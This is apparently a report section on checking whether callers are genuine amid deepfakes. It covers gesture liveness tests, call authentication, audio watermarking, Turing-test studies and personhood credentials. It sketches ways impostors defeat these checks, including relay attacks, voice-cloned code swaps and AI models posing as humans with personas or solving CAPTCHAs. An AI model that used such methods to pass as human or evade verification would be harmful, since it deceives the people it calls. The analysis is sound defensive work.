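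Each session began with the user holding still for two seconds. The system then asked for five to nine actions in random order, each with a time limit. Drtil describes an earlier version in which the user had ten seconds for each action, a head turn had to exceed 30 degrees, and a hand had to cover at least 30% of the face. A passive detector that had not been trained on either tool scored the video throughout.

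The detector separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while the volunteers held still, and 0.988 using its average score over the actions. The 72 attacks and 36 genuine sessions form 2,592 pairs of one attack and one genuine session. The detector ranked about 316 of these pairs in the wrong order in the still segment and about 31 during the actions.

The gestures may not deserve all the credit. The detector had only two seconds of stillness to judge but at least five separate actions, and averaging over more video makes any score steadier. The study has no comparison in which people sat still for as long as the actions took. The results for single actions, which are AUCs too, suggest that this matters:

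| Requested action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most of these differences from holding still are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is FaceFusion, which was harder to detect when the face was covered, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.910 when holding still. The researchers had switched on FaceFusion's optional occlusion mask, a segmentation step that leaves a hand in front of the face unaltered. The mask probably explains the result, since the hand then hides part of the forgery, but the researchers never ran FaceFusion without it to check. They also made eight such comparisons without adjusting for the number, so one was more likely to stand out by chance.

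Six people is a very small sample. The volunteers came from one broad ethnic group, and four were in their twenties. The complete system, which combined the detector with checks that the user had done each action, missed two attacks (2.8%) and refused four genuine sessions (11.1%). Even if the sessions were independent, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%, and the true refusal rate from 3% to 26%.

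The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. A genuine user who times out fails the check in practice, so the real refusal rate is probably higher than 11.1%. An attack that times out also fails, so the real miss rate may be lower than 2.8%.

### Response time

For all six volunteers, the system also took longer to accept an action during attacks than in genuine sessions, with a median difference of 1.0 second. The pooled medians were 3.1 seconds for genuine sessions, 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It worked best when the volunteer had to cover part of the face (0.800), the task where the images were least useful for detecting attacks.

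Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, measured a delay of 0.05 seconds for InSwapper, the kind of face-swapping model that FaceFusion ran in Brno. If that figure is a fair guide, most of FaceFusion's extra half second came from the virtual camera, the system's trouble recognising a gesture on a false face, or the volunteer. An impostor with better equipment and some practice could probably shorten the delay.

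Genuine users can also respond slowly because of a slow connection, age or a stiff neck. A slow response therefore justifies a closer look but not a refusal. Before using response times, a verifier would have to measure what is normal among its own users, as Firc and colleagues advise.

### Why most alarms are false

The Brno error rates look less good when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 video sessions are attacks.

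- Of the 100 attacks, the check catches about 97 and misses about three.
- Of the 99,900 genuine customers, it refuses 11.1%, or about 11,089.
- It therefore raises about 11,186 alarms, of which 97 are real. That is 0.9%, or one alarm in 115.

The answer depends heavily on the share of sessions that are attacks. The last column of this table shows a check that misses 3% of attacks and refuses 3% of genuine users, which are the limits in the Homeland Security benchmark.

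| Attacks among all sessions | Real alarms, Brno rates | Real alarms, 3% for both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 24.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 49.3% | 78.2% |

One remedy is to let people who fail try once more. If the two attempts were independent, the refusal rate would fall from 11.1% to 1.2%, the miss rate would rise from 2.8% to 5.5%, and about 7% of final refusals would be real attacks. In practice the refusal rate would fall less, because a customer whose camera, lighting or face causes an error the first time is likely to have the same problem again.

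A pass is more informative, because at the Brno rates only about one in 32,000 customers who pass is an impostor, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. This holds only if impostors use tools no better than the two in the study.

It makes sense to save gesture tests for calls that already look suspicious, and to treat a failure as a reason for another check, such as calling back on a number on file. A bank should not accuse a customer because of a failed test, or approve a large payment just because the caller passed.

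### People who cannot do the gesture

Some genuine users will fail a live challenge no matter how good the detector is. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile on request. Someone with arthritis may not be able to turn their head 30 degrees or raise a hand to their face. A blind user cannot copy an animated figure on the screen, and a person who has lost their voice cannot whisper a sentence.

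Even willing people without such difficulties often get the task wrong. When other people in the PITCH study judged whether the genuine recordings contained the requested task, they said yes 86% of the time on average, but only 43% of the time for speaking while holding the nose. Most participants said they would be willing to do the ten best tasks, which take about six seconds each. Mittal and colleagues suggest adjusting the software's cut-off for callers with known speech impediments, but an organisation can only do that for someone it already knows, and an impostor could claim an impediment too.

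Passive methods have the same problem. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) propose estimating where on the screen the other person is looking and checking whether that fits what the call is showing them. A person with a squint could fail that test without knowing anyone had run it.

NIST requires identity services to look for steps that stop some people from getting through, document how they address them, and offer an easy-to-find way to complain. For biometric matching, it also limits how much worse a system may perform for any demographic group than for users overall. A six-person study cannot show whether a gesture test would meet such a standard. The simplest accommodation is another kind of check, such as a call back or a visit to a branch. The verifier should offer it to anyone who asks and make it as strict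 as the gesture test, since impostors will otherwise ask for it.

### Whether live fakes will always lag behind

The argument for performance challenges is that the verifier can pick any task and change it at the last moment, while the impostor has to fake it convincingly and immediately, with limited computing power. *PITCH* takes this argument furthest, claiming that "there will always exist an audio challenge" that a deepfake cannot faithfully reproduce, because the software does not model the physics of human speech.

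Developments since 2022 cast doubt on that argument. In GOTCHA, Mittal and colleagues set aside diffusion models, which build a picture by cleaning up random noise in many steps, because none was both fast and realistic enough for a live call. Luo and colleagues have since built a live face swap from a closely related kind of model. It redraws only the area around the face, takes four clean-up steps instead of 25 and uses only a short stretch of its earlier output. It runs at about 21 frames a second on one high-end gaming graphics card and stays stable in videos of up to ten minutes.

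This system also works from the complete original video, with the impostor's face visible. Luo and colleagues say that methods of this type better preserve expressions, lighting and objects in front of the face, which the GOTCHA tasks were meant to disturb. They tested it on film footage, not on a webcam user following instructions, so how it would perform in a gesture test is unknown.

The real-time limit remains. The new system shows each frame about 1.8 seconds late, compared with 0.05 seconds for InSwapper, and its output resembles the target less (0.58 against 0.74 on a face-recognition score). This delay is longer than the one in Brno, and a verifier who measured response times might notice it. An impostor would have to delay his voice to match the video and blame the connection for the lag.

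Voice conversion adds less delay. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a converter that runs on a single processor core with a total delay of about 212 milliseconds. Zero-VC has a design delay of 20 milliseconds, plus computing time of little more than a millisecond per 20-millisecond slice on a server processor. Neither delay would be noticeable on an ordinary phone call.

Impostors also need less data and training than they used to. In 2022, a good DeepFaceLab model typically needed about 4,000 varied pictures of the target and up to a week of training, while FaceFusion needs a few photos and no training for the particular face. Verifiers, however, can ask only for things that ordinary people are able and willing to do on a call. These tasks are few and publicly known, so an impostor can practise all of them in advance.

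Even if the PITCH claim is true and some task defeats every voice converter, a bank needs to know which task that is, and its customers need to be able to do it. Finding out requires testing each task against the tools that impostors are using at the time. Firc and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the tools change. D-CAPTCHA's tasks would have needed a new test within the year.

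## Cryptographic checks between phones

Phones can also check each other, without their owners having to remember a code word or turn their heads on camera. The most widely used system, STIR/SHAKEN, covers only the phone number and is often wrong. A newer check on Android phones is much more useful to families, but both people need Google's software. Even a perfect check would identify only the phone, and someone other than its owner could be using it.

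### Why caller ID can be false

A phone displays whatever number the calling side supplies. Some businesses use this lawfully, for example to show their main number on every outgoing call. Criminals use internet calling software to display false numbers. Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026) of Google write in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* that many people now refuse calls from unknown numbers, so scammers have begun to display the numbers of their victims' contacts.

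Scammers also often pose as banks. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 14 of its large US members for *Hijacking Trust* (2026). According to Benda, who cited the survey, the banks identified an average of 26,196 impersonation scams each in 2025, 150% more than the year before. Better counting may explain part of the rise. The 40% figure for fake calls quoted earlier comes from only two of these 14 banks, so it is not an industry average. Banking Dive reports that cases at Fifth Third, a regional bank based in Cincinnati, tripled over the same period, and that the callers can fake the city's area code.

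### How carriers sign a number

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that US carriers must apply on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telephone regulator, describes how it works:

1. The originating carrier, which puts the call onto the network, considers what it knows about its customer and the number.
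2. It writes a short record containing its own name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C, called an attestation, and signs the record with its private key.
3. The record travels with the message that sets up the call.
4. The receiving carrier looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. It can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

| Grade | What the originating carrier claims |
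|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to this number |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came in from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

This provenance mark records where a call entered the network and how much the carrier there knew, without asking the caller to do anything. It does not identify the speaker. A call from the grandson's phone gets an A rating whether he or a thief is holding it. An impostor posing as Fifth Third can rent a real number with a Cincinnati area code instead of faking one, and his carrier can then correctly give his calls an A.

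### Wrong grades and missing signatures

The signature shows that a carrier vouched for the number, but the carrier may have done so without good reason. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that carried a faked recording of President Biden's voice from spoofed numbers. Lingo had relied on its customer's word that the customer had the right to use the numbers.

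The FCC collected other evidence that this is common. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services, which analyses call traffic, found that some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so for 57%. Numeracle estimated that 48% of illegal calls had an A. These two firms have commercial interests in call labelling, but their figures both suggest that an A is weak evidence. It would help only if honest calls received one much more often than illegal calls do.

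Carriers sometimes assign the wrong grade by honest mistake. A customer may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which cannot see whether the numbers belong to that customer. Resellers can also put several companies between the caller and the carrier that signs the call.

Many calls also arrive with no signature. Older telephone equipment cannot carry signatures, so a call loses its signature if any part of its route uses that equipment, even when the carriers at both ends support the system. TransNexus, a firm that sells call-authentication software, reported that 49% of calls reaching US phones had a signature in October 2024 and 38% in September 2025. Some trade groups say that scammers deliberately choose the old routes to remove the signature. Most honest calls lack a signature too, so a missing one is no reason for suspicion.

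In May 2026 the FCC proposed to ban carriers from deliberately choosing such routes, require them to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet links, and specify what a carrier must know before it gives a call an A. These are still proposals, but the FCC has since adopted a narrower measure. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, internet phone companies will need new certifications before they get direct access to US numbers. These measures may reduce spoofing, but they would not identify the person speaking.

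### Android's fake call detection

In June 2026 Google began to release a check that does not depend on the carriers' signatures. Android Authority's *Google's got an easy new way to keep you safe* (2026) describes it as working person to person, where STIR/SHAKEN works at the level of the network. The phones communicate through RCS, the messaging standard that has largely replaced SMS on Android, and they encrypt the messages so that only the two phones can read them. If the grandson calls his grandmother, this happens:

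1. His phone places an ordinary call and, at the same moment, silently sends hers a confirmation over RCS.
2. Her phone matches the confirmation to the incoming call and shows no warning.

If an impostor calls with the grandson's number on the screen, the sequence changes:

1. The call arrives, but no confirmation comes with it.
2. Her phone sends a query to the grandson's real phone.
3. His phone replies that it is not making a call.
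4. Her phone displays a warning that tells her to hang up.

The query works like calling back on a known number, except that the phone does it in the background during the call. An impostor can forward a question about a secret to the real grandson, but a live relay is little help against this query, because it checks whether the grandson's phone is making a call, and the true answer exposes the impostor.

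Both people need Android 12 or later, with Google's Phone, Contacts and Messages apps installed and RCS available. In principle the check can work on any brand of Android phone, although Google started with its own Pixel phones. Someone whose phone came with a different calling app can install Google's and make it the default. The check does not run if the grandson keeps another app or has an iPhone. Lynch and colleagues point out that other companies could build the same feature because RCS is an open standard, but they don't name any that have.

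Google does not explain what happens when the contact's phone is switched off or out of coverage. The warning depends on a reply from that phone, so a grandmother should assume that she will see no warning if her grandson's phone cannot reply. A criminal who knows that the grandson is on a long flight could impersonate him then. It is also unclear what happens if the grandson is on the phone to someone else. Google paraphrases the reply as "I'm not making a call right now", which would be untrue in that case, and the check would work only if the phones also compare whom he is calling.

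Coverage grows slowly at first because both phones need the software. If 40% of people had everything installed, spread evenly through the population, both phones would have it on only 16% of calls. Families can do better by installing it together. The check also covers only calls that display a saved contact's number, so it doesn't help with a scammer who poses as a grandson and says he is calling from a police station. Google has a separate feature for calls that impersonate financial institutions.

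Google's announcement gives no figures for how many spoofed calls the check catches or how often it warns about a genuine one. The check is free, is on by default and requires no action from the user, so there is little reason to turn it off. A warning is a good reason to hang up, but the user can infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

### CallShield

Android's check needs an internet connection as well as a phone call. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, built a check that sends everything through the sound of the call itself, so that it could work on any phone line. The two phones must already share a secret key, which their owners set up beforehand. The check then has four messages:

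1. The caller's phone sends a short fixed signal, the start beacon, to announce that it wants to identify itself.
2. The receiving phone replies with a 64-bit nonce and a 64-bit number for the session.
3. The caller's phone feeds both numbers and the secret key into a keyed hash, a calculation that produces a short, random-looking string which nobody can feasibly predict without the key. It sends back the first 128 bits.
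4. The receiving phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a closing signal to confirm.

The messages travel as a watermark in the two people's speech. Software cuts the speech into 40-millisecond slices and hides one bit in each, which gives 25 bits per second. For each slice, one neural network generates a tiny change to the sound that encodes a 0 or a 1 and fits the speech at that point. Another network on the receiving phone, trained together with the first, reads the bit.

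Most watermarks carry a fixed label, such as one that marks a recording as AI-generated. In CallShield, the watermark carries the response to a nonce, a one-time value that the other phone sent a few seconds earlier. Anyone can use the software to hide bits in speech, but they need the key to produce the correct response. Replaying a recording of last week's call also fails, because it contains the response to last week's nonce.

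At the normal watermark strength, the receiving side read 92% of the bits correctly on clean audio. If the errors were independent, a 128-bit answer sent without error correction would arrive intact about once in 43,000 tries. The system therefore expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits with an error-correcting code, which can repair up to 55 wrong bits, more than the roughly 41 that an 8% error rate would produce. A 15-bit pattern before each message lets the other phone find where it starts.

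This makes the messages long. At 25 bits per second the timing works out as follows:

| Message | Sent by | Bits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start signal | Caller | 46 | 1.8 |
| Nonce and session number | Receiver | 526 | 21.0 |
| Keyed hash | Caller | 526 | 21.0 |
| Closing signal | Receiver | 46 | 1.8 |
| Total | | 1,144 | 45.8 |

Rabhi and colleagues measured 54.8 seconds for a run that succeeded on the first attempt. The fixed delays they added to keep the two phones synchronized probably account for the difference. If a message fails, the phone resends it, making up to three attempts in total. With retries, the check took 63 seconds on average and 106 seconds in the slowest run.

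Retrying the check and making the watermark a little stronger after each failure both matter a great deal, though a stronger watermark reduces sound quality somewhat. The table shows the share of genuine callers who completed the check when distortion affected a fifth of the audio.

| Audio | One attempt | Three attempts, same strength | Three attempts, rising strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.4% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
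| High frequencies removed | 70.0% | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| Only middle frequencies kept | 62.2% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The false reject rate was at best 0.8% on clean audio and about 5% under the worst of these conditions. Rabhi and colleagues report no false accepts of anyone without the key. This follows from the cryptography, which gives an impostor who guesses one chance in 2¹²⁸, and it should hold in practice as long as the software has no mistakes.

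The success rates are less certain. The tests used recorded telephone conversations and a computer simulation of the line, with noise, echo, filtering and changes in volume. Mobile networks also compress speech with codecs, which keep mainly what a listener needs and may discard a faint hidden signal. A test between two real handsets on different networks would show how close the success rate comes to 99.2% in practice.

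People would also have to talk enough for the check to work. The receiver's nonce needs 21 seconds of the receiver's speech, and the researchers found that silence and long, low vowels carry the watermark badly. A grandmother listening in shock to a sobbing voice may hardly speak. The check also takes about a minute, and by then an impostor has told his story and perhaps asked for money.

An impostor's simplest way around the check is to skip it. The caller's phone starts the check, and if the receiving phone gets no start signal, it treats the call as an ordinary unauthenticated one. CallShield therefore protects only people who notice that the confirmation is missing. In a better design, the receiving phone would display a warning whenever a call shows the number of a contact whose key it holds and the check does not succeed.

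A relay attack also seems possible, though Rabhi and colleagues do not discuss one. The keyed hash covers the nonce and the session number but not the phone numbers or the purpose of the call. An impostor could pose as the customer and persuade the real bank to call him back. While the bank's phone was trying to identify itself to him, he would call the customer, pass the customer's nonce to the bank and return the bank's answer to the customer. He would have to keep two slow exchanges in step while talking to both sides, which would be difficult but possible for an organised gang. Including both phone numbers in the hash would make the attack harder.

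### Reading short codes aloud

The idea that two phones can secure a call without help from the network is older. ZRTP, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2011, lets two phones that share no secret create one over an open line and then encrypt the call with it. The method, known as Diffie–Hellman, works like this with small numbers:

1. Both phones use the public numbers 23 and 5.
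2. The grandmother's phone secretly picks 7, and sends 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23.
3. The grandson's phone secretly picks 3, and sends 10, the remainder of 5³.
4. Her phone computes the remainder of 10⁷ and his the remainder of 17³. Both get 14, which becomes their shared secret.

Anyone listening sees 17 and 10, but could not feasibly work out the secret if the numbers were realistically large. An impostor who can change the messages between the two phones can agree on one secret with the grandmother and another with the grandson. He can then decrypt everything that passes and encrypt it again for the other side.

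Short authentication strings are meant to expose an attacker who intercepts the call. Each phone calculates a short code from the values it sent and received, and displays it as a few digits or words, which the two people read to each other. If there is an attacker, the phones will have used different values and the codes will not match, except by chance. The 32-bit code in *Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (Krasnowski, Lebrun and Martin, 2022) would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion intercepted calls.

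The protocol is weakest when the two people read the codes aloud, because each must be sure of hearing the other. Krasnowski and colleagues assume that people can tell this from the timbre and tempo of the voice. The researchers checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and found it secure when the people compared codes. In this check, an attacker could hear the spoken codes but not change them.

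Voice cloning removes that assumption. The impostor in the middle knows both codes. When the grandmother reads her code, he replaces it with the one on the grandson's screen, spoken in a copy of her voice, and he does the same in the other direction. He has to fake only a few digits, and the converters described earlier add far less delay than people would notice. Most listeners in the voice-clone experiments judged a clone to be the same speaker as the original.

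If an impostor calls the grandmother directly, his phone and hers create a shared secret and the codes match. Matching codes show that nobody is intercepting the call, which was the right thing to check when people could trust the voice at the other end. The codes still work if two people compare them face to face, but comparing them on the call adds little protection against a capable impostor.

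As an alternative to checking by ear, Krasnowski and colleagues let each device sign the values it sends. The other device checks the signature with a public key it received before the call. The Tamarin analysis showed that this was secure too, even when only one side could verify a signature. The protocol was not secure if the phones used neither signatures nor spoken codes.

### What a correct answer proves

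A correct answer shows which key was used, but not who used it. Anyone with the grandson's unlocked phone, including a kidnapper who is holding him, passes the Android check, CallShield and a signature check, and calls from the phone can carry an A. An AI system that calls from the phone also passes, with or without the grandson's permission, because the key does not show whether a human is talking.

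Malicious software is harder to notice than theft, since the owner still has the phone. Benda described criminals who pose as a bank or a technical-support service and persuade people to install remote-access software. A criminal who controlled the grandson's phone this way might be able to place a call from it or copy a key stored on it. Krasnowski and colleagues regard ordinary smartphones as unsafe for this reason and put the keys in a separate device between the headset and the phone, so that the phone handles only encrypted sound. That makes sense for diplomats and journalists but is too much trouble for most families, and somebody can steal the extra device too.

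Possession of the phone is still good evidence against the usual impostor, who may be in another country and calls thousands of people. He can copy a voice from a video posted online, but he has to steal or infect each phone separately, and that helps him only until the owner notices and warns the family. A screen lock makes a stolen phone much less useful. When enough money is at stake to make one person worth targeting, the receiver should want a second check, such as a safe word the owner has never stored on the phone.

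### How the keys first get there

Each of these checks relies on an earlier exchange that put the right key on the right phone. An impostor who takes part in that exchange passes every later check. Two relatives can exchange keys safely by meeting and having one phone scan a code from the other's screen. A bank can do it when a customer opens an account in a branch. Exchanging keys during a phone call brings back the original problem, because neither side yet knows who the other is.

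CallShield uses a separate secret key for each pair, so a family of six needs 15 keys. A bank with a million customers needs a million, and a thief who copied them could pose as the bank to every customer. With digital signatures, the bank would keep one private key and give every customer the same public key. But the signatures in Krasnowski and colleagues' protocol are 512 bits, four times as long as CallShield's answer, so hiding one in speech with the same error correction would take about 84 seconds instead of 21. A system with an internet connection could send the signature without this delay.

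Android users rely on Google and the phone companies to connect a contact's number to the right phone. Because users don't have to exchange anything by hand, the phone-to-phone check can reach far more people than CallShield could. This reliance probably also makes the check vulnerable to SIM swaps. A criminal who takes over the grandson's number may be able to register his own phone for RCS under it, and that phone would then confirm the criminal's calls.

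Phones also get lost, break and wear out, so people regularly have to replace keys. An impostor can claim to be the grandson with a new phone and ask the grandmother to accept the new key. If she agrees during the call, he doesn't need to break any cryptography. Replacing a key calls for the same care as the first exchange, which means meeting in person or, failing that, confirming through a relative who has seen the new phone.

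## Telling a human from an AI

A correct answer from the grandson's phone does not show whether he or a machine is talking. Some people only need to know whether a caller is human. A man who has met someone on a dating site, for example, may not care about her legal name but wants to know that she is a real person. Talking to a caller used to be enough to tell, but it no longer is. The most promising replacement is a credential that a trusted body issues once to each person, but the holder can let a machine use it.

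### What conversation can show

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 284 people over 1,023 games. In each game, the interrogator had five minutes to chat with the person and the machine on a split screen. Some of the language models received only a short instruction to seem human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

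The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 23% | 17% |

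Interrogators could spot ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing. But they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person nearly three times in four, probably because it better fitted their idea of a human. Giving the model a persona made a large difference, but an impostor can do that too. The interrogators also knew that one of the two was a machine, whereas scam victims usually don't know they might be talking to one.

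Most interrogators made small talk. Those who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right more often, but few people tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were not consistently better at it.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and a human. Of these, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three couldn't decide. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart. Judges who relied on writing style were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human,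 but the model could write it too.

Speech was harder to fake, at least until recently. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recorded dialogues to 397 people. In judgments collected by September 2025, these listeners mistook nine voice systems for humans between 7% and 31% of the time, and recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. A caller who sounds stilted may well be a machine, but developers can add hesitations, as the scripted "um"s in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment showed, so sounding natural doesn't prove that a caller is human.

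Software does better than people at telling humans from AIs in transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is, correctly identified the human 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for the original interrogators. Against machines with a persona, Opus fell to 59%, while GPTZero stayed accurate.

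On a call, however, a detector has no known human to compare the caller with. When GPTZero had to classify one witness at a time, its accuracy fell to 77%. It also did poorly on ELIZA, whose text is unlike that of the language models GPTZero was trained on, so it might also miss a new kind of model. On a phone call, the software would also have to transcribe the speech first, and a human reading from a script could be mistaken for a machine.

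### What has become of CAPTCHAs

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people but hard for programs, to keep automated visitors out. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, such as sliding a piece into place or clicking pictures in order. On plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. Scores fell when the researchers cluttered the page, and fell again when they also checked whether the clicks and movements looked like a genuine attempt.

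An attacker can succeed with a small model. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one on 12,000 CAPTCHA puzzles of 20 kinds, raising its success rate on new puzzles from 11% to 70.5%. With five tries at each puzzle, it solved 86%. Two people solved 94% of the same puzzles, so a site that made the puzzles harder would soon turn away customers.

Google has begun to move away from puzzles. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) announced a QR code challenge for suspicious visits in April 2026. According to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*, users scan the code with a smartphone to prove they are present. Google says it aims to make automated fraud uneconomic. This is a more modest goal than making fraud impossible, and a sensible one, because scanning a code requires a phone but not necessarily a person, and gangs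 can buy phones. Hashim (2026), in *Google’s New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users*, reports that the check needs Google Play Services, which some privacy-focused phones lack.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

A credential replaces the puzzle with an earlier, more careful check. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. The issuer, which could be a government or a private body, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can use it under a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The design relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could neither pass for a person face to face nor break modern cryptography.

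One common way to build such a credential works like this:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and has not enrolled before.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number and gives the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to a list of enrolled people.
3. When a service asks for proof, the phone combines the secret with the service's name in a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. The result is the holder's pseudonym there, and it is the same every time.
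4. The phone proves that its secret matches some entry on the list, without revealing which, and that the pseudonym came from that secret. The proof also covers a nonce, so nobody can replay it.
5. The service checks the proof and looks up whether it has blocked the pseudonym.

Step 4 extends the idea behind the Fiat–Shamir scheme. Blocking is useful because a person the service has banned cannot return under a new pseudonym. A fraudster with 10,000 AI callers would therefore need 10,000 people's credentials to give each caller its own.

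Adler and colleagues discuss four risks. Some people will find it hard to get a credential. Others may speak less freely online if they suspect someone can trace them. Issuers and large services could gain too much power, since either could shut a person out. Criminals may steal credentials or trick the issuer into granting extra ones. Using several issuers reduces the third risk but loosens the limit on credentials per person, because someone who enrols with five issuers has five credentials.

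### World ID Deep Face on Zoom

World ID is a working credential of this kind from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A person enrols in front of an Orb, a camera that photographs the face and the irises. Zoom (2026) announced in April that its meetings would support World ID Deep Face, which ties the credential to the video that other participants see. When someone joins, the World app on their phone compares three pictures:

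- the image the Orb took at enrolment
- a selfie the phone takes at that moment
- a frame from the person's live Zoom video

If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on the person's video. A host can keep people in a waiting room until they pass, or ask for a new check during the call.

The third picture is what makes this more than a login. Suppose an impostor poses as a company's finance director. If the check works as Zoom describes it, the results should be as follows:

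| Who is on the call | Badge? |
|---|---|
| An impostor with no World ID, using the director's face | No |
| An impostor with his own World ID, using the director's face | No, because the video doesn't match his enrolment |
| An impostor with his own World ID and face, using the director's name | Yes |
| A verified person reading out an AI's words | Yes |

The badge is most useful to colleagues who know what the director looks like, because it is evidence that the face on the screen is real. To a new supplier who has never seen her, it shows only that some enrolled person is there. It doesn't confirm that person's name, job or honest purpose, and the match covers only the picture, not the voice. An impostor might also pass the check with his own face and then switch on a face swap, so the host should ask for a new check just before anything important.

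A criminal who wanted the director's badge would need her phone or credential, and would have to get a false selfie past the phone and a false face into the meeting. That is much harder than a face swap alone. Zoom has not published error rates for the check, or any test against people trying to beat it.

The service was in beta in April, and a general release in Zoom's app store was planned for later in 2026. Zoom gave no figures for how many people use it. Until many more people enroll, few meetings that include people from outside one company could require the badge, so a missing badge is no reason to suspect a guest.

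### Iris scans and people without access

People can't change their irises if their scans leak, and many reasonably object to giving those scans to a private company. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the company to stop collecting scans there after complaints, including that it had scanned minors and that people had difficulty withdrawing consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country, where it had offered cryptocurrency to people who enrolled.

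The company replies that the user's own phone holds the images. Zoom says the comparison happens on the device and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive personal data. This answers the worry about a central store of photographs, but the issuer must still keep something to compare new irises with, to stop a person from enrolling twice. The company says it splits the code it derives from each iris into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, so that none can read it alone. Users still have to trust that the organisations will not combine the pieces and that the Orb does what the company says.

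Exclusion is harder to fix with engineering. A person needs a suitable phone and has to travel to an Orb, which may be in another country, and some people cannot give a usable iris scan. Adler and colleagues' design does not require biometrics, so an issuer could check passports or meet people in person. Banks and employers that ask for a credential should accept more than one issuer and, as with gesture tests, offer an equally strict alternative.

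### Lending a credential to a machine

A verified human can hand over the phone, or stay on camera and read out whatever a language model writes. This is a more serious problem than forgery because the proof is genuine and the issuer made no mistake.

Checking the face at each use deals with the first case, because a phone rented to a gang fails Deep Face unless its owner also appears on the video. Credentials that expire have a similar effect, since the lender must keep renewing them. The gang must then pay people to sit through calls, which removes most of the saving from automation.

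Blocking pseudonyms also raises the cost of fraud. Suppose a lender charges $50 for a credential, one fraudulent call in 100 succeeds, and the service blocks the credential after a single call. The gang pays $5,000 in credentials for each success, so thefts of less than that lose money. If nobody reports the calls and each credential lasts for 20 of them, the cost drops to $250. Blocking therefore works only where victims report fraud and somebody acts on the reports, and ordinary phone calls have no such arrangement.

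The service could also punish lenders, but they have the same privacy as honest users. If nobody can connect a pseudonym to a name, the police cannot find the person who rented it out. An issuer could keep a way to unmask people under a court order, but then it could no longer guarantee that nobody can trace them.

None of these measures detects a person who reads out a machine's words. The gaze tracking that Kohler and colleagues propose might detect eyes moving along lines of text, but many honest people read from notes. Others use a speech synthesiser because they cannot speak, or an AI interpreter. A rule against machine-written words would catch them and would be almost impossible to enforce. A personhood check is useful against mass automated calls and fake crowds, but it would do little to stop scam centres that already employ people to talk to victims.

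### Rules that make AI callers identify themselves

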